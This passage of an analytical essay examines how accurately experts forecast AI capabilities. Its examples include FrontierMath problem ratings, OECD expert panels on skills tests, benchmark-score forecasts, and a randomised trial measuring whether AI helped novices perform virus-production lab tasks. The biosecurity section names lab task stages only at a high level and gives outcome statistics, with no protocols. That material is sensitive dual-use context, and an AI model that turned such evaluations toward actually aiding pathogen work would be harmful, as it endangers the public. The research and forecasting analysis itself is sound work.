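This would be expected if the tiers tracked difficulty, but a single success is weak evidence. Epoch AI aims to spread the problems evenly across the four tiers, so a problem chosen at random would come from the lowest tier about a quarter of the time. The tiers also rank problems by importance, and an important problem can have an easy solution. There appears to be no published comparison of the contributors' difficulty estimates with everything AI has since solved.

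In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, members of the project's editorial board also predicted what AI will solve. Daniel Litt expected AI to solve a spate of "easy" problems, and perhaps some harder ones, over the next couple of months and years, followed by a lull. Dan Romik expected at least one dramatic new result within a year, but thought that breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would mostly involve finding counterexamples or rare mathematical objects. Thomas Bloom was more cautious about the rankings because mathematicians have often misjudged how hard a problem was, realizing it only when someone found a simple proof.

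Some well-known results match Romik's description. The solution to the unit distance problem was a counterexample. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. But Romik may have had the unit distance result in mind when he wrote. Announcements are also a poor test of predictions about which problems AI will solve first, because companies publicise their successes and rarely list the problems their models failed to solve. A fixed list of problems like Epoch AI's can show the failures too.

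### Difficulty labels in other subjects

Results from two language-based benchmarks differ on whether human difficulty labels also hold for AI. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tests Arabic grammar, spelling and comprehension with 150 multiple-choice questions written by five specialists in Arabic linguistics. Three annotators then labelled each question easy, medium or hard, and the majority decided the label. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) uses 8,640 French quiz questions on 288 topics, taken from a platform where people write quizzes for other people.

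| Benchmark | Models | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraLingBench (median accuracy) | 35 | 58% | 50% | 54% |
| TriviaRoomQA-French (average accuracy) | 30 | 60% | 52% | 48% |

On the Arabic test, models did slightly better on hard questions than on medium ones. One model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 50% on medium questions and 73% on hard ones. Zbib and colleagues suggest that hard questions may contain constructions or vocabulary common in training text, while medium questions more often require a model to combine several pieces of information.

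That may be right, but the test is too small to establish it. Only 26 questions are labeled "hard", so one question changes a model's score on them by almost four percentage points, which is the whole difference between the medium and hard medians. Testing more models wouldn't solve this, because they would all answer the same 26 questions. The two strongest groups of models did score a little lower on hard questions than on easy ones, at about 69% compared with 76%.

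The way Zbib and colleagues chose the questions may also have narrowed the differences between the levels. Before the questions were labeled, native speakers reviewed them, and only those they found challenging enough stayed in. Removing the easiest questions leaves a set that varies less in difficulty, which makes labels less predictive. Similarly, height is a weak predictor of success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall.

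The quiz collection has far more questions at each level, so its steady decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The kind of difficulty probably matters too. Quiz writers make questions hard mostly by asking about obscure facts, which are rare both in people's reading and in a model's training text. But a rule of Arabic syntax can be hard for a person to state or apply even though millions of sentences contain correct examples of it.

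Even on the quiz questions, the labels miss a large part of what makes a question hard for AI. All 30 models could give the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four could identify what appears on a pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. Most people would probably find the sphere question much harder, but encyclopaedias cover that kind of fact more systematically than details from popular fiction.

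To examine this, Mosolova and Seddah asked five French speakers to answer the same questions as the models on the models' six best and six worst topics. On the worst topics, people's accuracy fell gradually from the beginner level to the expert level, while the models stayed close to chance throughout. This is partly a floor effect, because random guessing among four options scores 25%, so a model that already scores about 25% on beginner questions has little room to get worse. But the low beginner scores also show that, on an unfamiliar topic, a "beginner" label did not indicate that a model would know the answer.

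Both benchmarks tested fairly small models, with at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results may not hold for the largest current systems.

### Why human difficulty can mislead

When a student solves a difficult problem in multivariable calculus, a teacher can safely assume that the student can also do single-variable calculus, because people learn that first. The teacher has seen this pattern in hundreds of students. The same inference is less safe for a language model because it doesn't learn from a syllabus.

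Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such inferences. They recruited respondents through an online survey platform, without selecting for expertise. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

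For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a small language model, BERT, could learn to predict the changes. Using BERT as a stand-in for human judgement, Vafa and colleagues estimated that people would revise their view in 46% of cases after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after seeing a right one. In one case, people who saw Llama-2 70B correctly track which positions players held in a football match became more confident about a nearly identical question, which the model got wrong.

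This kind of inference can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, ask it only arithmetic questions, and get only right answers. If the same user concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of all three types of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

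To check whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's estimated confidence with actual results. If *b* is the confidence that a model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

They then averaged and rescaled the scores so that the maximum was 1. The weight α reflects how serious a mistake is. With α = 1, confidence in a right answer counts as much as doubt about a wrong one, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%. With α = 99, wrong answers count far more, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure that an answer is right.

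Of the eight models compared, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). A stronger model gives more right answers, and each one can make people more confident that the model will answer other questions correctly, including some it will get wrong.

The reversal at the 99% threshold is small, however. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392. When α is that large, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, so people would have been a little over 60% confident in both models' wrong answers, with only a percentage point or two between them. Vafa and colleagues also based the comparison on 500 sampled pairs of questions. Their stronger finding is that people were overconfident about the wrong answers of every model tested. All eight models are now old, so the exact scores are mainly of historical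 interest. The survey also can't show whether mathematicians would do better within their own subject.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that human and AI errors are correlated if difficulty is measured well. They cite a study in *Nature* by Zhou and colleagues (2024), who used simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, whose difficulty can be increased in a controlled way. Models' success rates fell along a smooth S-shaped curve as difficulty rose. Romero and colleagues also point to software tasks, where the time a human needs predicts well whether a model will succeed.

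These measures differ from an expert's intuition because they come from the task itself or from people who attempted it. Romero and colleagues build their scales from school tests and other assessments with known human success rates, and use a language model to extrapolate those rates to the world population. If a share *p* of people would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is −log *p*. In base 10, the difficulty is 2 if one person in a hundred would get the question right, and 3 if one in a thousand would.

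They measure abilities such as reasoning and knowledge on separate scales, and find that current AI ranks higher relative to people on knowledge than on other abilities. Two questions that the same share of people answer correctly can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model. AI is more likely to solve a question that is hard because few people know the relevant fact than one that is hard because few people can follow the reasoning. A mathematician who rates both as equally difficult may be right about people and still misjudge which one a model will solve first.

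## Computer scientists judging whether AI could pass a test

Mathematicians who predict which problems AI will solve understand the problems but may know little about AI. Computer scientists know how AI systems work and what recent ones have achieved, which might make them better judges. From 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its tests of adults and school students, so that it could tell governments how AI compared with human skills. This work became a project called AI and the Future of Skills, in which the OECD tried several ways of combining the experts' judgements before switching to measured results.

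### How the OECD collected the ratings

Most of the evidence comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, a test of everyday reading and mathematics that about 250,000 adults took in its first cycle. In 2016, around the time of a two-day meeting, 11 computer scientists judged whether AI could answer each question, with "yes", "no" or "maybe". They rated 57 literacy questions about texts such as job postings and emails, and 56 numeracy questions about budgets, maps, charts and the like. Five years later the OECD repeated the exercise with 11 experts, six of them from the original group. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) compares the two rounds.

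Nobody had built an AI system for this test, so the experts were asked to suppose that a research team had one year and USD 1 million to adapt existing techniques to the questions. The right answer depended on what this hypothetical team would have achieved, so nobody could check the ratings directly.

The 2021 procedure was a version of the Delphi method, which combines expert judgements in rounds. Experts first give their estimates separately and anonymously. An organiser then shows them how the group answered and they revise their estimates, repeating this step if necessary. Anonymity makes it harder for a dominant personality to sway the group, and the feedback lets experts learn from one another.

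The 11 experts had two weeks to fill in an online survey. For each question, they rated their confidence that AI could carry out the task as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, or chose "don't know". They could also explain their reasons. Each expert then received a sheet comparing their own ratings with the group's average. Ten days after the survey, they met online for four hours to discuss the questions on which they disagreed most, and afterwards they could reopen the survey and change their answers. The OECD added this meeting, which a classical Delphi doesn't have, because only one expert in the group might know of a system that could do a particular task.

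None of the 11 changed a rating. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed the project's methods, suggest that the experts had already explained at the meeting how they would change their judgements. Rerating more than a hundred questions would also have taken a lot of time. But without a second set of ratings, the OECD couldn't measure whether the discussion had brought the experts closer to agreement, let alone made them more accurate.

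Other group methods emphasise accuracy more. In what Baret and colleagues call the classical method, organisers first test the experts on questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who did well. The OECD could have tested its experts on recent benchmark results they had not yet seen. However, valid weights are hard to obtain, and the testing may alienate the experts.

### Agreement on reading, two camps on mathematics

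The OECD counted AI as able to answer a question if most of the experts who gave a definite answer said yes. Ratings of 75% or 100% counted as yes, and ratings of 0% or 25% as no. The 2021 numeracy figures below also include ratings from four specialists in mathematical reasoning who joined in 2022.

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions AI could answer, 2016 | 55% | 80% |
| Questions AI could answer, 2021 | 80% | 66% |
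| Average size of the majority, 2016 | 75% | 74% |
| Average size of the majority, 2021 | 78% | 62% |
| Questions with two-thirds agreement, 2021 | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |
| "Maybe" or "don't know" answers, 2021 | 20% | 12% |

A majority of 62% means almost no agreement. About 13 of the 15 experts gave a definite answer to a typical numeracy question. If 13 people answered by tossing coins, the larger side would contain 61% of them on average.

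The experts had definite but opposing views on the numeracy questions. Five thought AI could answer at most about 20% of them, and four thought it could answer 80% or more. These two camps nearly cancelled each other out, so a single vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable. The experts also gave fewer uncertain answers on numeracy than on literacy, even though they agreed much more on literacy. An expert's confidence therefore did not indicate that colleagues would give the same answer.

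The literacy ratings look better, but part of the agreement may reflect general optimism about AI. If nine experts each said yes to a random 75% of the questions, the average majority would be about 76%, close to the 78% that the OECD found. The 75% is an assumption, but the example shows how large majorities can occur alongside the generally low kappas that Baret and colleagues report for the project. The experts' answers did depend somewhat on the question, since they reached a two-thirds majority on all seven of the easiest questions but on only seven of the 12 hardest.

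The experts rated AI lower on numeracy in 2021 than in 2016, but the OECD considers it implausible that AI became worse at everyday mathematics. It suggests that the experts may have overestimated AI in 2016, when there was less research on such problems to guide them. The change in the group of experts also affected the results. Among the six who took part both times, the majority view of AI's numeracy rose at every level of difficulty. Four of the six gave higher ratings than before and one stayed above 90%, but Vasile Rus of the University of Memphis lowered his estimate of the share of questions AI could answer from 70% to 2%. He explained that in 2021 he had imagined a much more general system.

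### Different answers to different questions

One numeracy question shows the logbook of a salesperson who drives to meetings. The test-taker has to work out her travel expenses for the last trip by multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily amount. Some experts gave a high rating because they said a team could train an existing system on many similar tables. Others accepted that this might work for the logbook but gave a low rating because they doubted that the same system could also handle all the other numeracy questions.

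These experts disagreed more about the task than about AI. According to the OECD, both optimists and pessimists thought that a collection of narrow systems could solve the test and that an AI with general mathematical ability could not yet be built. An optimist could rate the logbook question 100% and a pessimist 0% even if they held the same beliefs about current technology.

To remove the ambiguity, the OECD then described the skills behind the test in more detail, added nine example questions and asked experts to describe a single system that would attempt everything. The four specialists who used these instructions found them clear, yet one gave mostly negative ratings, another mostly positive ones, and two were in between. Research on mathematical reasoning was moving so fast that the ratings now depended on whether a specialist took the hypothetical year of preparation into account.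 The three with middle to high ratings argued that a team starting at that point would probably succeed within the year. The specialist with the lowest ratings judged the techniques as they stood, though he too thought that AI would probably succeed within a year.

Baret and colleagues also blame gaps in experts' knowledge. A specialist in language processing may not know the latest advances in computer vision, and so underrate AI on a question that includes a chart. Nobody can follow the thousands of published measures of AI performance. If one expert knows of a system that does the task and ten have never heard of it, a majority vote will give the wrong answer. Experts could share references to such systems at the meeting, but nobody went back to the survey, so the ratings never reflected what they had learned.

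There is some reason to be wary of the agreement that emerged in discussion. People accept a general statement about what AI can do more easily than they settle on a number, and they may go along with colleagues in a meeting. But the reasons the experts wrote in the survey before they met supported the same conclusion, which makes it more likely that the agreement was real and that the ratings had hidden it.

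Clearer questions would probably not remove all disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second milestone also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but the 69-year gap suggests the wording has a large effect. They add that even with the same definition, people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

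### From ratings to measured scores

The OECD wanted to update its results every few years, but experts were hard to recruit. The project asked 170 experienced computer scientists to complete a survey about the OECD's school science test, and only 18 did. More than half of those offered EUR 800 completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report. Each incentive group had just 11 people, so these rates are rough. The low response also makes it hard to know whether the 18 were typical of their profession.

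Baret and colleagues write that the project also changed course because experts kept referring to benchmark and competition results when they explained their ratings. The project decided to gather those results itself and have experts help select and interpret them. It kept expert ratings for areas where no direct measure exists.

The OECD also tested language models itself, using questions from PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. *Putting AI to the test* reports the mathematics scores, and *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports the reading scores. The same models appear to have no published scores on the adult test, so the comparison with the experts' ratings is indirect.

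| | Experts' 2021 rating, adult test | GPT-3.5, school test | GPT-4, school test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 80% | 73% | 85% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 35% | 40% |

The experts seem to have been about right on reading. Their rating falls between the scores of the two models, and GPT-3.5 appeared roughly a year after the 11 experts completed their survey, which fits the year of preparation they had to imagine.

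The experts look too optimistic about mathematics. A difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because an average adult answers 57% of the numeracy questions correctly and students averaged 51% on the PISA mathematics tasks. Another OECD article gives the models' mathematics scores as 28% and 46%, also well below 66%. But the experts were rating a hypothetical system that a team had spent a year adapting to the test, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were general-purpose models. It is hard to say how much such a team would have raised the scores. The pessimists, who gave AI 20% or less, underestimated even the unadapted models.

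The experts' reading rating was therefore closer to the measured scores than their mathematics rating. They had largely agreed on reading but not on mathematics. Ideally, ratings that experts agree on would be more accurate, but with only two subjects this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Forecasting a benchmark score avoids most of the OECD's difficulties, because the benchmark exists and somebody will eventually publish a result. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It also surveys superforecasters, generalists who forecast accurately in past tournaments.

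The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* asked experts in late 2025 to predict the best score any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, reaching the median expert's figure for 2030 about five years early.

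The forecast was off, but the score is noisy. A reader's comment under the article points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The best score by a single model therefore rose from one problem to five, but the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from three to five.

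A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. This is unlikely for any one model and problem set, but the forecast was about the best result any model would get. With many models and new problem sets appearing, the record will often go to a model that was both good and lucky. Experts who estimated how capable a typical leading model would be, without allowing for luck, would have predicted too low a record.

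In an earlier study, the institute found that domain experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. Three such errors are better evidence than one, but they are not independent. Improvements in language models raised scores on all three benchmarks, so anyone who underestimated those improvements was likely to be wrong about all three.

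Forecasts of records also look too pessimistic at first, because a record can only rise. A forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as the record passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. For example, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard would reach at least 60% by 2030, and if they are wrong, nobody will know until the end of that year. Anyone who judges the panel before then will see most of its underestimates but few of its overestimates.

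The OECD's experts were much less cautious in 2021, when most of them expected AI to be able to answer every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. Models now solve research-level mathematics problems on FrontierMath, so they can probably handle numeracy questions such as working out a salesperson's travel expenses. Questions with pictures may be harder. The experts in 2016 gave AI their lowest rating on a question about counting the bottles in a package, because the wrapping hid much of each bottle. The 2021 forecast was therefore probably close, though perhaps slightly too optimistic.

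In 2016, three of the experts had also made a forecast for 2026, and theirs was more pessimistic. They expected AI to answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions, although the full group thought AI could already answer about 75% of those numeracy questions in 2016. The three were among the most sceptical members of the group, which shows how much a small panel's forecast can depend on who is in it.

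Scores are especially hard to predict because they can change very quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of their release. Suppose that a benchmark's best score rises along an S-shaped curve from 10% to 90% in two years. If *t* is the time in years since the score passed 50%, the score is

1 / (1 + 9^(−*t*))

If a score rises from 25% to 50% in six months, a forecaster who expects progress six months too late will predict 25% when the score is already 50%. A timing error of only half a year can therefore produce an error of 25 percentage points, and expecting progress six months too early would produce an equally large error in the other direction. The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard was wrong in a different way, because the median expert expected the rise from 14% to 33% to take about four years.

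A median also hides how unsure the experts were. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that about half of the total variation in the forecasts comes from the uncertainty each expert expresses and about half from disagreement between experts. If variation means variance, the standard deviation of all the forecasts combined is √2, or about 1.4, times that of a typical expert. Someone who relied on a single expert's range would therefore underestimate the panel's overall uncertainty.

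## Virologists forecasting how much AI would help novices in a laboratory

A benchmark score measures what an AI system can do on its own. Governments and AI developers also want to know about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. One of their main worries is that AI could help somebody with no training make a dangerous virus. Forecasting uplift requires judging how well people would do without AI and how much AI would add. Virologists should be able to judge at least how well people would do without AI.

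In the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial that made it possible to check both. Chance decided which participants got AI. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters to predict them.

### The trial and the forecasts

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five laboratory tasks with minimal instructions and no human help. Three core tasks modelled the main stages of making a virus, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

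Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%) and four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table also includes the rates that the trial's designers assumed when calculating how many people to recruit.

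| | Completed all three tasks, internet alone | Completed all three tasks, with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

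If the virologists' medians had been right, about 23 people would have finished without AI and 31 with it. Only five finished without AI, and bad luck can't plausibly explain that gap. The superforecasters' medians imply about six and 12, so they were nearly right about the group without AI but too high about the group with it. If 16% of novices could finish with AI, a trial of this size would have four or fewer successes only about 0.3% of the time.

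### Errors about novices and errors about AI

The virologists erred mostly by overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected more than four times as many novices to succeed without AI as did, but they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third. The superforecasters' estimate of the success rate without AI was close, and they expected AI to double the rate.

Nine successes are too few to measure a ratio precisely, so it is hard to say which ratio was better. The observed ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, which let them use the many partial successes. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.3 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). They chose this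 analysis after the trial, once they knew how few people had finished.

The virologists' forecast of 1.3 is closer to these estimates than the superforecasters' 2, but both lie well inside the intervals. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have found no significant difference even if the superforecasters had been right about the ratio.

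The ratios in the table also need careful reading because they compare group medians, and the two medians may come from different forecasters. Suppose three virologists predict that AI will raise the success rate from 10% to 30%, from 30% to 90%, and from 40% to 40%. The medians are 30% and 40%, as in the survey, and their ratio is 1.3, even though two of the three virologists expected AI to triple the rate.

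A high forecast for novices without AI also limits the factor by which AI could raise their success rate. A rate of 30% can't rise by more than a factor of 3.3, while a rate of 8% could rise twelvefold. Odds have no such ceiling, and the superforecasters still expected the larger effect when it is measured in odds (a ratio of about 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the virologists). In percentage points, the virologists expected the larger effect, with AI adding ten points compared with the superforecasters' eight. The virologists' forecast of AI's contribution was therefore better only if the contribution is measured as a multiple.

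### How sure the difference between the groups is

With only 17 virologists, a few unusual answers can shift the results considerably. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the virologists' forecasts and everyone else's. The p-value was 0.065 for the forecasts with AI and 0.18 for those without. A p-value of 0.065 means that a gap at least this large would appear in about 6.5% of such surveys even if the groups did not really differ, and the usual cut-off is 5%. The evidence of a difference between superforecasters and all the experts was even weaker, with p-values of 0.24 and 0.73.

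These were t-tests, which compare means, but the headline figures are medians. Parry and colleagues therefore also repeatedly resampled their respondents and recalculated the medians each time. The superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of these samples. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which seems a little generous because up to a quarter of the samples gave a different one.

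In their notes, Parry and colleagues report scoring all 77 participants on 12 questions with known outcomes. The most accurate fifth were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be about a 1.5% chance that none of the 17 virologists made the top 15. This calculation may overstate the evidence, since Parry and colleagues tried several cut-offs before choosing the top fifth. Still, the virologists probably didn't do worse just by luck.

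### Do experts forget what beginners find hard?

One explanation is that virologists have forgotten how difficult their work is for a beginner. Someone who has done a procedure hundreds of times stops noticing most of the decisions in it, and so leaves them out when imagining a novice's attempt. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. This explanation fits the forecasts, in which the people who knew the laboratory work best expected the most from beginners.

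The results for the separate tasks make the picture more complicated. Parry and colleagues did not publish the virologists' forecasts task by task, but Hong and colleagues give the rates they had assumed themselves. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the actual ones:

| Core task | Assumed, internet alone | Actual, internet alone | Assumed, with AI | Actual, with AI |
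|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

More than half of the novices managed to grow cells without a teacher. Biologists usually learn this from a mentor, because it takes careful handling and an eye for whether the cells are healthy. One would expect experts to overrate beginners at this task in particular, by forgetting how much practice the skill took. Hong and colleagues write that success was in fact much higher than anticipated, although the 53% in their own calculation was nearly right.

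The largest error was about DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. An experienced biologist may make such choices almost without thinking. If the curse of knowledge contributed to the error, it may have made experts overlook the difficulty of choosing materials more than the difficulty of the manual work. This is a guess based on the designers' assumptions, which drew on pilot tests as well as expert advice, so it may not apply to the virologists surveyed.

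Modest errors about each task also compound into a large error about all three. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of succeeding at all three would require a 67% chance on each, and a 6.6% chance would require 40%. A virologist who expected 67% instead of 40% would overestimate success by a factor of 1.7 on each task and 4.5 on all three. This calculation is rough because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, so the tasks were not independent.

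Dropouts explain very little of the gap between the forecasts and the results. Hong and colleagues counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, which a forecaster might not have allowed for. But even if all nine successful participants were among the other 128, that group's success rate would be only 7%.

A better rival explanation is that the many beginners virologists have watched were unlike the participants in the trial. Students in a virology laboratory have usually chosen the subject and have a supervisor who catches their mistakes, whereas the participants had nobody to ask. Virologists would then meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of practice with good feedback when judging supervised students, but not when judging novices working alone. A 30% forecast might have been reasonable for the students they know.

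It is also possible that the superforecasters gave lower numbers simply because few people finish anything difficult. That habit would make their forecasts more accurate in this trial whatever they knew about biology. Asking the same people about both easy and hard tasks for beginners could separate these explanations, because superforecasters who always guess low would do badly on the easy ones. Parry and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from one noisy comparison.

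Well before the survey, people disagreed about how capable beginners are in a laboratory. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls this a major point of disagreement that the trial has helped to settle.

### The written test that AI passed early

A few months earlier, experts had made a different mistake about AI, this time involving the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting questions on which the model Beam scored 52%. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test's makers developed it with 57 virologists, and it had 322 multiple-choice questions. The version in the *Beam Model Technical Report* has 279, and Beam's score comes from the 107 that don't require images.

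Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test, and the median respondent thought it would not happen until after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

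The best of five teams is a somewhat arbitrary standard, but the forecast would probably have been wrong under a different one too. According to METR's article, o3 also outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. The experts therefore underestimated AI progress by at least five years, and the forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard erred in the same direction. The experts were well qualified, since 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

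The generalist superforecasters expected a similar wait, so their forecasting record gave them no obvious advantage here. This makes it less likely that they did better on the laboratory trial because they understood AI better.

### Underrating the model and overrating its help

Experts underestimated how well AI would do on written tests, then overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. The two surveys had different respondents, so the same people may not have made both errors, but one belief could explain both. An expert who thinks that knowing how to troubleshoot an experiment is the hardest part of virology would expect AI to take years to learn it, and would also expect a novice who can consult an AI that had learned it to do well.

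However much a model knows, a novice in the laboratory still has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's advice makes sense, and carry it out. Suppose that novices notice and describe half of their problems well enough, and correctly carry out half of the good advice they receive. If the model's advice is right 40% of the time, they solve 10% of their problems. If it is right 80% of the time, they solve 20%, and if it is always right, they still solve only 25%.

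A written test removes most of the steps a novice would face in a laboratory, because an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in technical terms. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices given AI for written biology tasks outperformed novices with only the internet and, on some measures, experts. Beginners can therefore get useful knowledge from a model when somebody else has written the question, but the study did not test anyone's ability to do the work by hand.

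The trial's results support this explanation but don't prove it. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image, so they had to describe what they saw in words. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a movement that is hard to describe. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this comparison.

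The models also made mistakes, often recommending the wrong materials when participants were assembling DNA. The group with AI first requested materials sooner than the other group, but did not get the right ones any faster. An expert would have caught some of these errors, but a novice often can't, so a forecaster who imagines using the model personally will overestimate how much it helps a novice.

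A larger share of the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and among participants who succeeded in growing cells, those with AI finished sooner. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a later step in a task has also passed the earlier ones. Still, forecasters who expected AI to help people make progress were probably right. Their mistake was to assume that this progress would lead to completion within eight weeks.

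The forecasters may have expected a large effect for reasons that have little to do with biology. Hong and colleagues cite research on 100 social science projects in which forecasters, on average, overestimated how much an intervention would achieve. The participants' beliefs also suggest that AI seems more helpful to people who aren't using it for the work. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group came to think that it helped them less, while those without it, who were in much the same position as the forecasters, became more convinced that it would have helped.

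Forecasters may have overestimated AI's help partly because the earlier result had surprised them. By the second survey, they could have known that o3 had outscored most virologists, and they may have raised their expectations of AI generally. According to METR's article, experts who looked only at benchmark results had thought the risk was higher than the trial suggests. This explanation is speculative because no published comparison follows the same experts across both surveys.

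### How the forecasts changed

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result and one another's predictions. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. In the first survey, they had expected 27% with mid-2025 models.

The forecasters may have overcorrected. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, but four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, even without allowing for better models. They seem to have moved their estimates to the observed rate and added a little. Their closer agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because they had all seen the same result and each other's answers.

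The forecasters' views on the risk of an outbreak changed less. In the first survey, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. After learning the result, 26 people lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A small change is reasonable because an outbreak can start with a laboratory accident or a trained biologist, and the trial did not test either of these.

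The forecasters' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial with a larger effect, in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did. The experts in the earlier survey had given more weight to the written test. Their median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on that test.

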